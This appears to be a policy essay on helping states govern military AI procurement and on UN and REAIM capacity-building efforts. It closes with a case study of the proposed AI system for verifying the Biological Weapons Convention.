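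A hypothetical coastal state wants to stop boats that smuggle weapons to an armed group. A foreign company offers to sell its navy a system that watches radar and camera feeds and raises an alert when a boat looks suspicious. The table applies Argüello's list to this system.

| Capacity | What the coastal state would need to do |
|---|---|
| Concepts | Agree with the supplier on what counts as "suspicious" and what a human has to approve |
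| Law and policy | Decide when an alert is enough to justify stopping a boat |
| Assessment | Test the system on local boats, in local weather |
| Procurement | Find out who the subcontractors are, who can see the data and which foreign laws bind the supplier |
| Supervision | Keep logs, and repeat the test after every update |
| Red lines | Decide in advance what the system must never do, such as direct gunfire without an officer's order |
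| Incident response | Name an officer who can switch the system off, and know whom to phone in neighbouring capitals |
| Accountability | Settle who answers for a wrongful boarding, and what the supplier owes |
| Decommissioning | Delete data, cancel the supplier's access and stop anyone from reusing the software |

Suppose 400 innocent boats pass each day and the system wrongly flags 1% of them. That is four false alarms a day, which the navy can check. Then the company installs an update overnight and the rate rises to 3%. The patrols cannot check twelve false alarms a day, so the crews start to ignore the alarms.

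The navy could have caught this by running both versions on recordings of 1,000 harmless boats, stored on its own computer. The old version would have flagged about 10 of them and the new one about 30. This comparison doesn't take much skill in machine learning, but the contract has to let the navy test each update before the company installs it.

Argüello wants a government to settle five things before it signs: who controls updates, which foreign laws bind the supplier, what right the buyer has to test and audit the system, who is responsible after an accident, and whether the buyer can leave. If the coastal state quarrels with the supplier's government, an export ban could shut the system down. If the company owns the recordings that naval officers have labelled over five years, a new supplier would have to start again. Argüello warns that a state in this position becomes dependent on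 its supplier while believing it is buying a capability.

A company may refuse to give a small customer these rights, but six neighbours that all want the same system would be harder to refuse. They could share the cost of one independent test of the system's security. Each would still have to measure false alarms on its own coast, because fishing boats differ from one coast to another. Their contracts would also have to let them show each other the results.

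Argüello's order of work suits a state that has time. A government whose neighbour has just bought armed drones may not wait until it has all nine capacities, and Argüello doesn't specify how much of each is enough or what they would cost. For the patrol system, a reasonable minimum would be a local test, the right to refuse updates, an officer who can switch the system off, and exit terms. The buyer has to negotiate the exit terms at the start, because it will have little bargaining power later.

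"Governance first" is also politically difficult because states that sell advanced systems could use it as a polite excuse to withhold them, and some governments have asked the UN for the technology as well as the training.

### What states asked for at the UN

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), which the Netherlands and South Korea had secured, by 159 votes to 2. Member states resolved to bridge the divides between countries, but the help they called for was modest and included no promise of funds or technology. States should assist developing countries "on a voluntary basis" by exchanging good practices and lessons learned, and UN staff could help spread knowledge if governments volunteered the money.

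The Assembly also asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The result was the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (A/80/78, 2025), which Bruun and colleagues describe as the secretary-general's first report on the subject. Governments had about two months to reply, and thirty-one did so in time. Egypt was the only African state among them. Writing a reply takes staff, so the report probably underrepresents the governments that most need help.

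The states that replied wanted shared knowledge, exchanges of good practice and technology transfer. They worried about relying too heavily on outside suppliers and about a widening technological gap between states. Several thought that new rules shouldn't hinder peaceful uses of AI, especially in developing countries. The summary gives no count of the governments that made each request. In its reply, Argentina asked for cooperation to strengthen capabilities and close technological gaps, but opposed general or premature rules that would limit the independent development of legitimate defensive technology.

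Governments also disagreed about where to hold talks. Several wanted a dedicated UN working group, while others thought it was the wrong time for a new process. Secretary-General Guterres recommended a dedicated process open to all states and encouraged capacity-building so that every state could participate meaningfully.

The Assembly settled for less in its next resolution, 80/58, which set up three days of informal talks. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. UNODA dates the vote to 1 December 2025, as does Argüello, although some accounts give 5 December. (The UN often issues the text of a resolution several days after the vote, which may explain the difference.)

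Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the new resolution. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution, but its delegation said the new one risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). Klare connects this position with President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI.

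The American objection was about where the talks might lead. The process has grown each year, from a written report to a meeting and, most recently, to a longer dialogue. Guterres had also openly recommended a process to deal with the subject "comprehensively". The delegation was therefore right that the process was expanding, although each step so far has produced only more discussion, and three days of informal talks are far from centralised control.

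Some states that voted in favour also had reservations. India voted for the resolution as a whole but abstained on two paragraphs. In its explanation of the vote, India (2025) held that humanitarian law, the law of war, governs armed conflict. It doesn't accept that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict, and it considers human rights law outside the First Committee's subject.

### The Geneva talks and the vote that followed

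UN members met from 15 to 17 June 2026 to discuss military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls the meeting the first of its kind under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia's representative firmly opposed anything binding, and the meeting reached no consensus, but most participants thought further talks would be useful.

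Capacity-building got 90 minutes of the 18-hour agenda for UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The speakers were a technical official from Kenya's defence ministry, a professor from Ecuador and Argüello. The organisers asked which stage of a system's life has the most urgent gaps, and whether states would benefit most from workshops, toolkits or exchanges between officials. In a separate session on procurement, they asked what a state needs to make an informed purchase. The speakers in that session included a lawyer and a co-founder of a drone company.

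These were good questions for the coastal state, but there is little public evidence of firm offers in reply. Klare's account of the meeting mentions no government promising money, staff or equipment.

On 30 October the First Committee adopted a third resolution on military AI, with 171 states in favour, five more than in the committee's vote a year earlier. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026). Small states would gain most from this dialogue if the organisers fixed the topics well in advance. A coastal state, for example, could then send the engineer who tested its patrol system to the session on procurement, instead of sending a diplomat to every session.

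### The help on offer

UNIDIR set up a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in summer 2026. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said the money came from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The United States and Russia contributed even though they had voted against resolution 80/58, perhaps because they object less to research and discussion than to a process that could end in rules.

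In October the centre launched a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers. Geiss was vague about what it would do. The centre is also writing voluntary guidelines for companies, which could help buyers more directly. If the guidelines included warning customers before every update and letting them test it first, the coastal state could cite them when negotiating its contract. A company could still refuse, but it would have to explain why.

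UNIDIR has also published draft guidelines for governments that want to write a national strategy on AI in security and defence. Much of the benefit of writing a strategy comes from the meetings it requires, so one copied from a template without those meetings would be worth very little. The coastal state's navy, foreign ministry and justice ministry would have to agree on who approves a purchase and who tests the product, ideally before any vendor makes an offer.

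The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) offer governments principles to adopt. The 2023 summit in The Hague ended with a "Call to Action" and the 2024 summit in Seoul with a "Blueprint for Action". At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, only 35 of the 80 states signed the recommendations, which included assessing the risks of military AI in more detail (Ermert 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Governments that won't sign a voluntary text are unlikely to accept a binding one soon.

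The REAIM organisers also held regional consultations in Chile, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Türkiye in 2024. Meetings like these may reach governments that never send the UN a written reply. In other regional efforts, defence ministers from the Americas issued a declaration in 2024, and Southeast Asian defence ministers issued a joint statement in 2025. Guterres encourages regional bodies to develop their own measures for openness and confidence-building.

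Most of these offers are discussions and documents, and no organiser has publicly promised to send someone to help the coastal state test its patrol system. Argüello comes closer, proposing a minimum package for every state that includes model contract clauses, checklists for judging suppliers, incident report forms, and voluntary exercises. A visiting team could add practical help. The IAEA already sends experts to review a state's nuclear security on request, and Argüello suggests that similar reviews among states could work for military AI without exposing secrets.

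### Whether capacity-building delays binding rules

Supporters of a treaty have good reason to distrust more workshops. In November 2026, after more than a decade of discussion about autonomous weapons, 128 states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. Nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

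Both countries have experts on autonomous weapons. They opposed a firmer agreement for political reasons, so training other countries' diplomats didn't cause the delay, and cancelling the training wouldn't end it.

Governments have not agreed on AI and nuclear weapons either. The NPT review conference in May did not address the subject. In the General Assembly's 2025 session, 118 states voted to demand human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Britain, France, Russia and the United States were among the nine that voted against. Some nuclear-armed states had already committed separately to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, so voting against the resolution didn't necessarily mean opposing human control.

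Still, a government that dislikes a proposed rule can argue that other states aren't ready to negotiate it, and a long training programme makes this excuse sound more reasonable. Some governments also sincerely believe that early rules would be bad. The best protection against delay is never to make training a condition for starting negotiations. For autonomous weapons, states can train diplomats and negotiate at the same time. The drafting will take two years, about as long as a short diplomatic posting, so a diplomat who learns this winter how to read a clause on human control could use the skill almost immediately.

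### Whether donors teach their own positions

A government that pays for a course usually has opinions about the subject. Even the offer of help in resolution 79/239 reflects an opinion, because it includes lessons on the "responsible application" of military AI. Several governments told the secretary-general that they oppose norms of responsible use because there is no consensus on the concept. Some also consider "meaningful human control" too poorly defined, and one view was that it could hamper legitimate research.

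India's vote shows why a course can't always avoid taking sides. Teaching diplomats that human rights law applies to military AI in wartime follows the General Assembly's resolutions but contradicts India's stated position, while omitting the subject leaves them unaware of one of the main legal disagreements. It is better to explain both positions and who holds them.

Technical lessons are easier to keep neutral, since a false alarm rate of 3% is the same for every delegation, but the examples used in them may still be biased. If the supplier's government trains the coastal state's officers on the supplier's own patrol system, the officers may never see a competing product or hear about that system's faults. That could influence their government's decisions more than a lecture on law would.

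Five donors fund UNIDIR's centre, which gives it some protection because no single government pays for everything. But each donor may be able to discourage work it dislikes. A course on the weaknesses of AI targeting, for instance, might embarrass several of them. A small state that can send people to only one programme could ask its organisers who pays, who chooses the teachers, and which subjects they left out.

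### Whether shared knowledge helps a rival

The skills that protect a buyer can also improve a weapon. A team that can measure how often a system mistakes fishing boats for smugglers can use the results to correct it, whether the navy uses the system to inspect boats or to sink them. Argüello proposes starting with practices that aren't sensitive and leaving access to operational systems until later. This works well for contract clauses and lists of questions, which would help a rival's forces very little. Detailed test methods would help them more, and a list of known faults in a system already in service could reveal how to defeat it.

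China argues the opposite, that restrictions do the harm. In December 2026 the General Assembly again passed a Chinese resolution promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses of technology, according to CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026). China's foreign ministry said that building barriers around science and technology went against what people want. Some governments also warned against discriminatory export controls in their replies to the secretary-general. A developing country that wants image-analysis software to monitor its crops has a fair complaint if a supplier refuses because an army could use the same software. The supplier's worry is also fair, and a promise of peaceful use does little to settle it, since the buyer could later give the software to its army without outsiders noticing.

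Governments sometimes benefit from making a rival's system safer, because software that mistakes an exercise for an attack endangers both sides. More accurate software would reduce that risk, but it would also make the rival's forces more effective in a war. So it makes sense to share ways of stopping a system or explaining its mistakes before sharing anything that improves its accuracy. For example, if a patrol system mistakenly sent a naval crew after a neighbour's coastguard vessel, both governments would want a phone line staffed day and night, which they could set up without revealing anything about the software.

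## A test case: the proposed AI system for checking the biological weapons ban

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, using a new AI system for verification "that everyone can trust". Such a system would need biologists, AI engineers, customs analysts and diplomats, and some organisation would have to employ them. The proposal is therefore a good test of whether governments have the expertise it requires.

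### What the United States has put forward

Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the proposal, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a sceptical account on the specialist disarmament blog The Trench. The White House and the State Department published no accompanying plan. The convention's members met in Geneva that December to discuss how to strengthen the treaty, but the United States did not submit a working paper, the usual way to introduce a proposal.

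The fullest explanation so far came at a side event in Geneva on 15 December 2025, where DiNanno spoke alongside officials from the departments of war, health and energy. He suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect an attack early, trace its source, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He turned to verification only in his last paragraph, where he called for "new thinking" and did not mention AI. Someone from a nongovernmental organisation asked how anyone would prepare AI for verification and make sure it worked. The Trench reports that the speakers sidestepped the question.

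In March 2026 DiNanno promised the Senate that the system would come soon, but he named no data sources, operator or budget when he described the arms control bureau's work. When the treaty's members met again in August, the only working paper submitted by the opening day was from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities. More than fourteen months after the speech, there appears to be no public specification, budget or timetable for the system.

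The State Department's layoffs in July 2025 had already removed staff who could have helped write a specification for the system. By August 2026 the administration was reviving its biosecurity work after earlier cuts to the departments involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*.

### Why this ban is hard to check

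The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans items according to their purpose, whereas nuclear inspectors look for plutonium and enriched uranium, which have few innocent uses. CBW Events' daily report on the Geneva talks, *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), explains that the treaty prohibits any relevant material or technology unless the owner has it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This wording covers even pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, but it also means that the same fermenter is legal while it makes a vaccine and illegal while it grows anthrax for a weapon. Lewis's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that negotiators once considered restricting breweries for this reason.

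Somebody therefore has to judge what the owner intends. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) identifies the treaty's critical weakness as the difficulty of proving malicious intent and the resulting lack of a verification mechanism. It proposes looking at several indicators together, including technical risk, negligence and how open a state is. Older methods relied on lists of dangerous pathogens and visits to facilities. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) describes both as increasingly inadequate, and a list can't include a pathogen that has only just been designed.

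Mistakes can be deadly. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite pictures and soil samples both seemed to connect it with weapons, but the plant made medicines. Lewis says the suspected weapons were biological, although American officials said at the time that the soil contained an ingredient of nerve gas.

The convention has 189 members, but its support unit has only about four staff, compared with 340 at the test-ban organisation. The World Health Organization and its counterparts for food and animal health could help explain a suspicious outbreak. But UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) points out that these organisations only supply expert information and do not determine whether a state has complied.

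### The failed protocol and the new working group

In the 1990s the members began negotiating a legally binding protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits, investigations and a permanent organisation. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat and could expose the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories. Governments barely discussed verification for the next two decades.

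In 2022 the ban's member states agreed to set up a working group with 60 days of talks over four years. It covers seven topics, including verification, and decides by consensus, so any member can block the result. Its draft report would create three new bodies.

- **A science advisory mechanism.** A large group open to experts from every member would review new developments, and a committee of up to 25 experts would write the reports. Temporary groups could study particular subjects.
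- **A cooperation mechanism** would use a trust fund to help countries with training and other projects. Many developing countries see this as their side of the bargain, because the treaty also promises them access to peaceful biology.
- **A group on compliance and verification**, open to all members, which would consider possible methods. The review conference in 2027 would have to establish it. An AI system would most naturally come up here.

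The latest completed session took place from 17 to 21 August 2026. By its end, delegations had at least provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text, up from about 75% in February, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This percentage overstates how close they are to success, because no state is bound by any paragraph until everyone accepts the whole report, and the remaining paragraphs include some of the hardest. Exporting countries want to keep their right to refuse sales of sensitive equipment, while some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also lists export controls among the most contested issues.

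The United States itself raised some of the difficulties over verification. In February it wanted the new group to consider only the treaty's first two articles, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons, while many delegations wanted a wider scope. In August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding". A Dutch diplomat found compromise wording on most of what the group would discuss, but not on whether any measures might be binding.

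Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was still optimistic but that without agreement the process "risks imploding". A few delegates have begun to ask openly whether a different forum would work better. CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and could accommodate investigations of alleged attacks. The working group's tenth and final session opened on 7 December and is due to end on 11 December. Guterres urged delegations to reach consensus this week and to give the new mechanisms "the people and resources they need to succeed", according to *AI boosting biological weapons threat* in Hürriyet Daily News.

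The talks are already short of people and quickly lose experience. In February the draft provided for a larger support unit but left the number of new staff blank. When the August session split into parallel groups, some small delegations said privately that they couldn't follow them all, since several have only one person available most of the time. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations taught diplomats how scientific advice works. By February 2026 perhaps only a handful of those diplomats were still in the room, according to CBW Events, because the others had moved to new postings.

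### What an AI system could do under present rules

Members could adopt an AI system without a new treaty if it only helped them use the information and procedures they already have. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes what this might involve. The table adds the staff each step would need, who would probably employ them and who could settle a disagreement.

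| Step | Staff needed | Likely employer | Who settles a disputed alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check annual declarations for gaps and changes | Data engineer, translators, a specialist in the forms | The convention's support unit | The state that filed the declaration corrects or explains it |
| Compare them with trade, publication and outbreak data | Machine learning engineer, microbiologist, customs analyst, epidemiologist | A national government, or an institute under contract | Nobody yet; members could appoint a panel of scientists to review the evidence |
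| Decide whether an alert deserves a question | Biologist with factory experience, intelligence analyst | Each government | Each government, for itself |
| Question the state | Diplomat, treaty lawyer, scientific adviser | Foreign ministries | Members can consult one another, but nobody can give a binding ruling |
| Investigate | Inspectors, epidemiologists, forensic microbiologists | Governments and laboratories that lend experts to the UN | The Security Council for a complaint that a state broke the treaty; the Secretary-General's experts can report on alleged use |

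The declarations are the obvious place to start, but many are missing or restricted. Members are supposed to report every year on matters such as high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. In its 2025 annual report, the support unit counted declarations from 113 members. Of these, 74 were restricted to other members, leaving 39 public declarations, from about a fifth of the membership. AI could translate the forms, find blank answers and detect when a laboratory drops out of the list. It couldn't do much about the 76 members that filed nothing, though help with the paperwork might persuade some to start.

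Comparing declarations with other records is more ambitious, but it has a precedent. UN inspectors exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme in 1995 partly by tracing its imports. Iraq had bought tens of tonnes of the nutrient used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Software that continuously compared imports with declared needs might detect such a discrepancy much sooner. But the inspectors in Iraq also had Security Council authority to enter sites and demand documents, which no one has under the convention.

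Suppose a country declares one vaccine plant. Customs records show that the plant has imported four large fermenters in a year. Its scientists have stopped publishing regularly on anthrax vaccines, and the animal health authorities report anthrax in cattle nearby. An AI program could assemble these facts in minutes, and together they look alarming. But a microbiologist might find that the fermenters are the right size for a new veterinary vaccine, and an epidemiologist might know that cattle in the district catch anthrax naturally every few years. The scientists may have stopped publishing because a commercial partner wants their results kept confidential.

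None of this proves the plant is innocent, either. Someone would have to ask the government about it, judge the answer and perhaps ask again. If each alert took ten analyst-days, as in the earlier example of satellite pictures, 100 alerts a year would occupy four or five analysts, about as many as the whole support unit employs.

Open countries would probably get most of the alerts. A country whose laboratories publish 500 papers a year gives the program far more to flag than one whose laboratories publish five. Georgetown Security Studies Review warns that the system could end up scrutinising the states that choose transparency. The alerts might even make states less open, because governments can keep their declarations private and face no penalty for not filing one. The members could reduce this risk by also asking questions when a country doesn't file a declaration.

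The proposal's main weakness is in the table's last column. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that a state should receive notice of an alert, the reasons for it and time to reply in writing, and that members should then consult under the treaty if doubts remain. This procedure is fair, but it gives no one the power to settle a dispute. In 2022 Russia used the treaty's consultation procedure to accuse the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories, and the members did not agree on a conclusion. Russia then asked the Security Council for an investigation, but only Russia and China voted for it. Better software would not have changed the result, because the governments disagreed about whether the accusation was honest, and any permanent member of the Council can veto an investigation of itself.

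Some uses of AI avoid this problem because they don't involve accusing a state. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, published by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, examines how AI could help national authorities oversee laboratories and control exports. Companies that make synthetic DNA could use AI to recognise dangerous sequences that aren't on any list. The companies would employ the sequence analysts and decide whether to fill an order. These measures would help a government stop criminals and terrorists inside its borders, but they wouldn't reveal a weapons programme run by the government itself.

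Researchers in Hamburg are developing an AI model that could help check compliance with the biological weapons ban. It learns the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process and raises an alert if the fingerprint changes, which could mean that someone has substituted a harmful strain. UNIDIR (2026) describes this as early-stage research that also aims to protect the factory's confidential details. The developers would still need bioprocess engineers to explain harmless changes, and a state willing to allow the instruments in its factories, which no treaty member currently has to do.

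### Who could run a trial

An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a voluntary one-year trial using declarations and public data, without visits. The organisers would judge it by whether declarations became more complete, how many questions members asked and resolved, how many members took part, and whether they found it fair. Those measures would show whether governments liked the system, but not whether it could find a weapons programme. To test that, the organisers could prepare files on invented countries, some with a hidden programme, and compare how many of the hidden programmes the AI system and unaided analysts each found. They should also count false alarms.

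A small trial might need six people: two engineers, a microbiologist, an epidemiologist, a customs analyst and a lawyer or diplomat. People with these skills already work in health ministries, universities, customs services and national laboratories, but no organisation employs such a team to check this treaty. Adding six people to the support unit would more than double its staff, and the treaty's members would have to approve that by consensus.

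The United States could set up the team much faster by paying for it and employing it at one of its national laboratories. But Iran, Russia and others would then have reason to suspect that the system was checking their laboratories more closely than American ones. It would be better for several governments that distrust each other to run the same program on the same data and compare the results, as the seismologists did. Each government would need at least one person able to check the others' work, so the one-person delegations would still depend on somebody else's judgement.

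### The dispute over the proposal

Fluegel (2025), a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that experts have focused too much on whether the technology would work. Fluegel agrees that AI can't fill the verification gap by itself, but sees a political opportunity. American governments had resisted verification for two decades, Russia called Trump's idea "brilliant", and a president who wants to export American AI might pay to give poorer countries tools for research and declarations. Fluegel therefore thinks the treaty's members should offer Trump projects that serve both his aims and theirs.

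That depends on whether American interest lasts and extends to what other members want. The record since then is discouraging. The United States has tabled no proposal, questioned binding measures and, in August, objected to letting the cooperation fund take money from donors outside the treaty, such as the European Union. The Netherlands said at the same session that it was unlikely to contribute if the EU couldn't. Despite its praise, Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting on 15 December 2025. Fluegel had warned that the opportunity would close without quick action. The United States had already agreed in 2022 to put verification back on the agenda, so the speech was a smaller change than it seemed.

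The Trench argues that there was never a concrete plan. Most of its evidence is good. There was no concept note or working paper, and a side event hardly touched on verification. The blog also cites Trump's tone and posture during the speech, which is much weaker evidence. The lack of public documents doesn't prove that officials aren't working on the system, since some of the work could be secret. DiNanno's trip even counts against the blog's conclusion, because it was a sign of unusual interest. The blog's author has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years and remembers only three earlier visits by an American secretary or under secretary of state. Still, other governments would need to examine a system "that everyone can trust", and they can't examine a secret plan. Nothing made public since then has answered the blog's main complaint.

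Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, doubts that states can agree on any limits to the use of AI for biological weapons. Lewis thinks they would first need a shared fear, like the one the Cuban Missile Crisis created about nuclear weapons, and then a shared belief that they had to act. The talks would have to involve few participants and have the support of the major nuclear powers' leaders. Lewis sees little sign of this in China or Russia, and suspects that China might negotiate mainly to slow American progress.

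The history of the biological weapons ban supports only part of this. No biological equivalent of the missile crisis preceded the ban. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for an agreement, and the treaty followed in 1972. But Washington and Moscow first agreed on a common draft between themselves, which supports Lewis's preference for small negotiations. The working group's experience also supports it, since a few delegations have held up a package that most others accept.

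Lewis also argues that biological weapons are easy to make but so hard to use that almost nobody has used them, and that AI doesn't change this. It is doubtful that they are easy to make, since most of the beginners in the trial by Hong and colleagues failed at far simpler laboratory tasks. It is also doubtful that they are so hard to use, since Japan's army spread plague in China during the Second World War and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. Lewis is right that most governments find a weapon unattractive if it can infect their own side, but that risk is less likely to deter a group that doesn't expect to survive.

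Lewis's conditions apply to a new agreement restricting AI. Trump proposed using AI to check an agreement that 189 states have already joined, which requires less from them than joining a new one would, and a voluntary trial would require even less. Lewis's point about consent still applies, because it is difficult to verify biology remotely without the cooperation of the state concerned. A government with a secret programme could stay out of the trial or file a plausible but false declaration.
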